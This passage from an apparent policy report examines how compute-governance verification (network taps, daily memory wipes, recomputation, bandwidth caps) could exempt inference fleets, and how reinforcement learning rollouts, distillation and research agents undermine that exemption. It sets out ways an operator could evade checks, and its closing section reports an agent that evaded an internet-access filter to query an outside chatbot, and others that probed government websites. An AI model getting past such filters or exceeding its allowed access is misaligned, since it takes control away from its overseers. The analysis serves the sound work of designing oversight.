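Suppose taps surround the imaginary hall of 100 GB300 racks and the verifier wipes the entire hall once a day. At 40 per cent of the chips' eight-bit peak, a secret run could complete about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a little over 1 per cent of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, before a wipe erased its progress. If wiping takes as long as Amodo estimates for the GB200, the hall would lose 3 per cent of its operating time. Weekly wipes would reduce that loss to 0.4 per cent but would allow a run seven times larger.

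Disks make wipes much harder. Amodo estimates that wiping a GB200 system's 15 terabytes of disk space as well could take more than 24 hours, so daily wipes would be impossible and weekly ones would take up at least 14 per cent of operating time. But if the disks were left out, the operator could save its training run on them. Amodo plans to investigate faster wipes and data centres that keep storage separate from the compute trays.

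Amodo thinks the memory that can't be wiped should come to less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). If that limit applies to each compute tray, the hall's 1,800 trays could together retain up to 1.9 terabytes, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each. A training run could therefore keep its model weights through a wipe, though it would lose the other values it normally stores.

### How close the technology is

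Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They found plausible workarounds for every implementation problem they identified, but concluded that methods based on chips, taps and sensors could probably still be circumvented until research made substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes much closer to ready because these need no new technology.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* relays a more recent status review by Amodo, which found significant progress on the underlying algorithms. The review rated the security of recomputation servers, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits as not on track. Nobody had begun trying to defeat a recomputation system in organised tests.

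Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps. It also supplied the H200 and the current sensors that Kimpson used to detect hidden training. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum workable design, in which the operator declares its work and the verifier checks it with devices added to existing data centres.

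Much of the equipment for taps already exists. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 network devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. Verification would also need a device that removes hidden messages from the format and timing of network traffic, and Cankaya says nobody has yet built one with fixed circuits that an attacker can't reprogram.

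Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights, might eventually replace the isolated cluster. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take about 670 chip-hours, which a large operator could easily supply. But the model is small by frontier standards, and these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce the rounding on real AI chips.

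### What proving an exemption would cost

Cankaya says the added equipment should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, a fleet of a million would cost about $31 billion, so the added equipment should cost under $3.1 billion, and ideally under $310 million. These percentages are targets rather than estimates from a working installation. Cankaya's cost estimate for taps assumes that total traffic is no more than 100 times the expected traffic from inference requests.

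Recomputation should need little hardware. Cankaya thinks the isolated cluster might need as few as three racks, since it checks only a sample and doesn't have to respond quickly. Installing the taps is a much larger job. With 200 chips in each monitored group, a million-chip fleet would need 5,000 sets of taps. Engineers would have to power them, connect them without disrupting service, and prove to both sides that no cable bypasses them. Guards or cameras would also have to watch the sites continuously.

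Access to weights and user data may be the hardest part for operators to accept. The data would stay inside the facility, but the isolated cluster includes computers that the operator doesn't trust. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from this cluster could matter. The operator would also have to keep users' prompts and answers, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the verifier might ask, which could conflict with promises to delete conversations.

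A domestic regulator could use a simpler system. It might accept NVIDIA's signatures and rely on one trusted cluster instead of three. It also wouldn't need the part of Cankaya's design that examines what customers use a model for, because targeted coverage only requires the verifier to distinguish inference from training. But it would still need evidence of completeness for every exempt hall.

Whether an exemption saves money depends on what the rules require. Registering inference chips or reporting how they are connected would cost an operator far less than installing taps and isolating a cluster. Stricter rules, such as a licence for each large training run, would add almost no direct cost for an honestly declared inference fleet, because no large models are trained on it. The main burden would be the monitoring, and proving completeness requires much of the same monitoring.

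## When inference is part of building a model

An operator could prove that a fleet had run only declared inference and still have used it to build its next model, because much of development now consists of running models rather than updating their weights. This is a problem for the fifth premise of targeted coverage, that exempt chips cannot do what the rules target.

### How reinforcement learning divides its work

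Reinforcement learning repeats a three-stage cycle, which *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes for models that use tools. First, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. It writes a command, an isolated computer environment runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next command. A typical software task takes 30 to 50 such turns, and the full record is called a rollout. Second, software scores the rollout, using either fixed tests or another model as the judge. Third, a group of chips computes gradients from a batch of scored rollouts and updates the weights. The chips that generate rollouts then load the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

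Only the weight updates need a backward pass and gradient synchronisation. Chips that generate rollouts do much the same work as chips that run a coding assistant for customers. The main difference is that a public service may keep the same weights for weeks, while the rollout chips need new ones every cycle or every few cycles.

Some attempts take far longer than others, and chips that wait for them sit idle. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the longest 1 per cent of answers were more than ten times as long as the median. Many developers therefore run rollouts and updates at the same time on separate chips, and accept rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. Hu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, keep several versions running at once so that each attempt can finish on the version that began it. They used this system on thousands of accelerators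 to train a model with about 500 billion weights. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar separation for training coding and search agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the rollout chips receive new weights after every update, and unfinished attempts continue with them.

The two groups can use different hardware in different places. Gao and colleagues, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested their system on a cluster of 96 H800s and another of 32 H20s. They reserved 32 H800s for updates and used all the other chips for rollouts. Each cluster had a fast internal network, but only 200-gigabit Ethernet connected the two. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) reports that large reinforcement learning jobs increasingly have to combine chips from several clusters.

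Some developers still run rollouts and updates on the same chips. In the setup that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, the two stages take turns, so engineers do not have to decide how many chips each one gets. A rule on training clusters would cover all of those chips. It would also give developers a new reason to separate the stages, because the rollout chips might then qualify for an exemption.

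### How much of the work is inference

Published figures for rollouts' share of the work range from a quarter to more than four-fifths, partly because they measure different things. Gao and colleagues report a week-long production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, in which five GPUs generated rollouts for every one that computed updates. The run trained a model with hundreds of billions of weights for Qoder, a commercial product. *PEARL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a much smaller model learned to solve software problems, with four times as many GPUs used for rollouts as for updates. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports another coding experiment, which split 64 GPUs evenly between the two tasks. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts arithmetic operations instead of chips or time.

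| Source | What it measures | Rollouts' share |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, production run | GPUs | 83% |
| Gao and colleagues, test on 32 GPUs | Time per cycle | 54% (updates took 23%) |
| *PEARL* | Running time | 82% |
| Hu and colleagues, citing earlier work | Time per cycle | 50–80% |
| *Li²SAO* | GPUs | 50% |
| *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* | Arithmetic operations | 25% |

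In the last row, generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations. This assumes the developer trains once on every token it generates. If it discards half its rollouts, generation's share rises to 40 per cent.

Generating rollouts takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic because memory speed limits generation, leaving much of a chip's computing power unused. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20 per cent of a chip's peak performance, compared with 15–35 per cent for pretraining. If updates ran at 30 per cent of peak and generation at 5 per cent, generation would do a quarter of the arithmetic but take two-thirds of the chip time. A threshold set in operations therefore understates how much hardware rollouts occupy.

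The share of frontier development that consists of reinforcement learning is much harder to estimate. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, say that increased spending on reinforcement learning is producing major gains in capability. This is an informed industry judgement, but they don't support it with a share of total compute. Epoch AI has described the public data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin.

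Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model, including reinforcement learning, used more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Composer is a specialised coding model, so this is weak evidence about the largest general models.

Rollouts could account for a significant part of the chip-hours behind a new model even if reinforcement learning took only a moderate share. If reinforcement learning took a fifth of the chip-hours, and rollouts took five-sixths of that, rollouts would account for 17 per cent of the total. If reinforcement learning took half, rollouts would account for 42 per cent.

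### Exempt chips in the training loop

A reinforcement learning run on 300,000 H100s that divided its chips in the same ratio as Alibaba's production run would use 50,000 for updates and 250,000 for rollouts. A rule that covered only the chips computing updates would exempt five-sixths of the hardware that produced the new model. The operator could truthfully say that the 250,000 chips ran only inference.

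Cursor's Composer 2 model shows how this can happen in ordinary commercial practice. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pretraining an existing model, then carried out large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor says the second phase ran across several regions. Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive* describes a model with 1.04 trillion weights, whose new versions went through ordinary cloud storage to Fireworks AI, a separate inference company.

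Fireworks AI says it reused production inference capacity to generate rollouts and could share that capacity between serving and training. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it doesn't give the number of chips involved. But Fireworks runs models for other companies, so its fleet would be an obvious candidate for exemption.

Scoring can also move to shared hardware. Gao and colleagues first reserved GPUs for a model that judged rollouts, but those GPUs were busy only about 6 per cent of the time. Moving the judge to an internal cloud platform that assigns chips when a job needs them raised utilisation to 88 per cent. A verifier inspecting such a platform would find many users' short inference requests, including some that help to train a new model.

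IFP argued in 2025 that US export controls were written when inference was a small part of frontier development. The controls left the H20 mostly unrestricted, although developers could use it to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. Alibaba's experiments support this concern. On mathematical tasks, six H20s finished rollouts in 49–79 per cent of the time that two H800s took, at about the same total cost. The H800s were faster on a game that required many turns, so the H20's advantage depends on the task.

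Researchers working on AI hardware limits acknowledge the problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that bandwidth caps "may not be effective" against reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they want future work to examine whether reinforcement learning under a cap could still produce significant gains. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the safety researcher Josh Clymer also doubts that communication limits alone would slow development based on reinforcement learning, though according to a later note, some additional checks are probably workable.

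Ansari goes further and warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". The reasons include more powerful fine-tuning and models that improve their answers by computing for longer after training. Ansari also finds that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

### Synthetic data, distillation and fine-tuning

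Unlike reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data does not require new weights to return regularly to the inference fleet. A developer can have a finished model write millions of worked solutions, store the text, and train another model on it months later. Because the fleet runs one declared model throughout, it could pass every technical check.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Ansari relays a scenario in which a developer trains a teacher above a regulatory threshold, never releases it, and uses it to produce a marketable student below the threshold. Targeted coverage would apply to the teacher's training, but the teacher could generate its answers on exempt chips. A company can also distill another developer's model, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude.

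Fine-tuning can be done without a large cluster. According to research that Ansari cites, it usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used for pretraining. One per cent of DeepSeek V3's training is about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which a single GB300 rack could complete in under two and a half days at 40 per cent of its eight-bit peak. For a model like Grok 4, 1 per cent would take the same rack more than a year. A limit on traffic between racks therefore allows many useful adaptations, but not every kind of post-training at the frontier.

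### Whether a base model is still needed

Defenders of targeted coverage can reply that all this work starts from a pretrained model, and that pretraining still needs a large cluster. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. It compares ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best results came from using most of the compute for pretraining when the pretrained model was weak, and from giving reinforcement learning a larger share once the model was strong enough.

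The same study measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeded. For the larger models, more reinforcement learning hardly improved this rate and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining could still raise it. A rule on pretraining clusters would therefore control something that developers can't fully replace with rollouts.

Restricting pretraining would not control models that already exist. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the freely downloadable weights of Kimi 2.5, another company's model. The finished product ranked third on an index of coding agents. Cursor did more pretraining on code, which a strict rule might cover, but it didn't need to repeat the original pretraining. A government could slow the development of new base models this way while developers continued to improve the ones they had.

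### Where the updates run

Computing the weight updates for a large model still requires a group of tightly connected chips. A verifier that can find this group has a good starting point for investigating the whole run, but the group may be much smaller than the run. In the 300,000-chip example, the 50,000 H100s computing updates fall just below the American threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which takes about 50,500 H100s in eight-bit arithmetic. To catch such a run by its update cluster alone, a regulator would have to set the threshold six times lower than the run's total size suggests.

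The alternative is to count inference as training when it contributes to an update. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend this for the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. They would count all computation that directly contributes to changes in a deployed model's weights, unless a specific exclusion applies. They note that synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself, have blurred the older division of model development into stages.

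At least one developer has followed a similar approach. *Thomson* (2026) reports the compute used for the Thomson 1 models under the EU's guidelines. Each reinforcement learning stage used 32 NVIDIA B200 GPUs to run a model that judged outputs. The developer counted these chips as training hardware for the whole stage, although they ran only inference.

Counting the inference that generates training data measures more accurately what went into a model, but a chip's power draw and network traffic can't show whether someone will later train on the chip's outputs. A verifier would need records of the training data at the update cluster, and would have to trace that data back to the chips that generated it. This is realistic for a cooperative developer that keeps good records. It is much harder when the rollouts come from another company's fleet, or when the developer stores synthetic data for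 months before using it.

### Getting new weights to the fleet

Bandwidth caps offer a more physical answer, because the new weights have to reach the chips that generate rollouts. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. At Lucid Computing's proposed cap of 125 megabytes a second, loading it takes:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 125 megabytes a second = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours

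Sending 1 terabyte takes 11.6 days at the limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. Without a cap, Gao and colleagues sent a 61-gigabyte model between their clusters in about 30 seconds. At that speed, 1 terabyte would take about eight minutes.

| What the rollout chips receive | At 125 megabytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| One full set of weights (1 terabyte) | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days |
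| Sixty full sets, one after another | 5.6 days | 1.9 years |
| One update compressed to 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 2.8 hours |

The looser cap would slow reinforcement learning without stopping it. The longest cycle in Alibaba's production run took 1.5 hours, so a 2.2-hour load would sometimes become the slowest step. But the chips could keep generating rollouts with old weights during the load if they had enough spare memory. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, using rollouts generated with weights up to two versions old improved early progress and only slightly slowed later progress.

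The tighter cap is a much stronger obstacle if developers have to send full sets of weights, because each pod could load only seven sets in 90 days. But Fireworks says it sent compressed updates instead. It doesn't say how small they were, so the hundredfold compression in the table is only an illustration. At that ratio, even the tighter cap would allow several updates a day.

Checking new weights on the trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose would be more reliable than only slowing the delivery of those weights. If exempt fleets could load only registered models, the verifier could count how often the model changed. A public service might register a new version every few weeks, while a reinforcement learning run might need several a day. If the rule also allowed only one load every 48 hours, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, a 90-day run could use at most 45 versions.

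This control would have to cover small files of fine-tuned weights and compressed updates, or developers could change a registered model without replacing it. It would also restrict companies that update their products often for ordinary reasons, and it would not address synthetic data generated by a model that never changes.

Whether the fifth premise holds therefore depends on the rule's purpose. It is fairly sound if lawmakers mainly want to control the pretraining of new base models. If they want to control frontier development as a whole, the premise is false unless the exemption strictly limits how often a fleet's weights can change, and even then it leaves out synthetic data.

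### Agents that do AI research

Inference can also speed up development without producing training data. For example, a research agent is a model that writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results, often for hours at a time. The agent's own weights don't change, so a classifier would correctly label its work as inference, and recomputation would confirm that it ran the declared model.

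Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The figure was for August, when people still supervised this work, and was up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so the exact number may be unreliable.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also provides some outside evidence of a change. In its analysis of the code behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share of working days on which contributors added code representing very high effort rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that AI is helping, although more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in AI.

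Agents that propose new training methods still need chips to test them, and a rule could cover large experiments. But many experiments are small, and agents can do useful work, such as making software run faster, without training anything. If most of the gain from agents came from such work, a rule that limited only large training runs would do less to slow development.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's response to a September 2026 incident shows that a developer may worry about running its models as well as training them. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a Press Trust of India report from that month, says that an agent in a training run evaded a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)"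 for its most capable models.

The Associated Press gave a different reason for the pause, linking it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both outlets' headlines called it a pause in training, but OpenAI's wording was broader. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

The incident on 20 September also shows a problem with basing safety rules on this boundary. An agent acts by generating text and commands, so it probably contacted the chatbot while producing a rollout, not while other chips were updating its weights. If those rollouts had run on an exempt fleet, the rule would not have covered the hardware involved in the incident.

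To verify a pause like OpenAI's, an outside party would have to check inference fleets as well as training clusters. It would also have to distinguish a model that only answers questions from one that can run code or use the internet. None of the power or telemetry classifiers tested so far attempts this. Lucid's isolated pods might help, because software outside them could record or block every tool call. The operator would then have to accept the kind of monitoring on its inference fleet that targeted coverage was meant to avoid.
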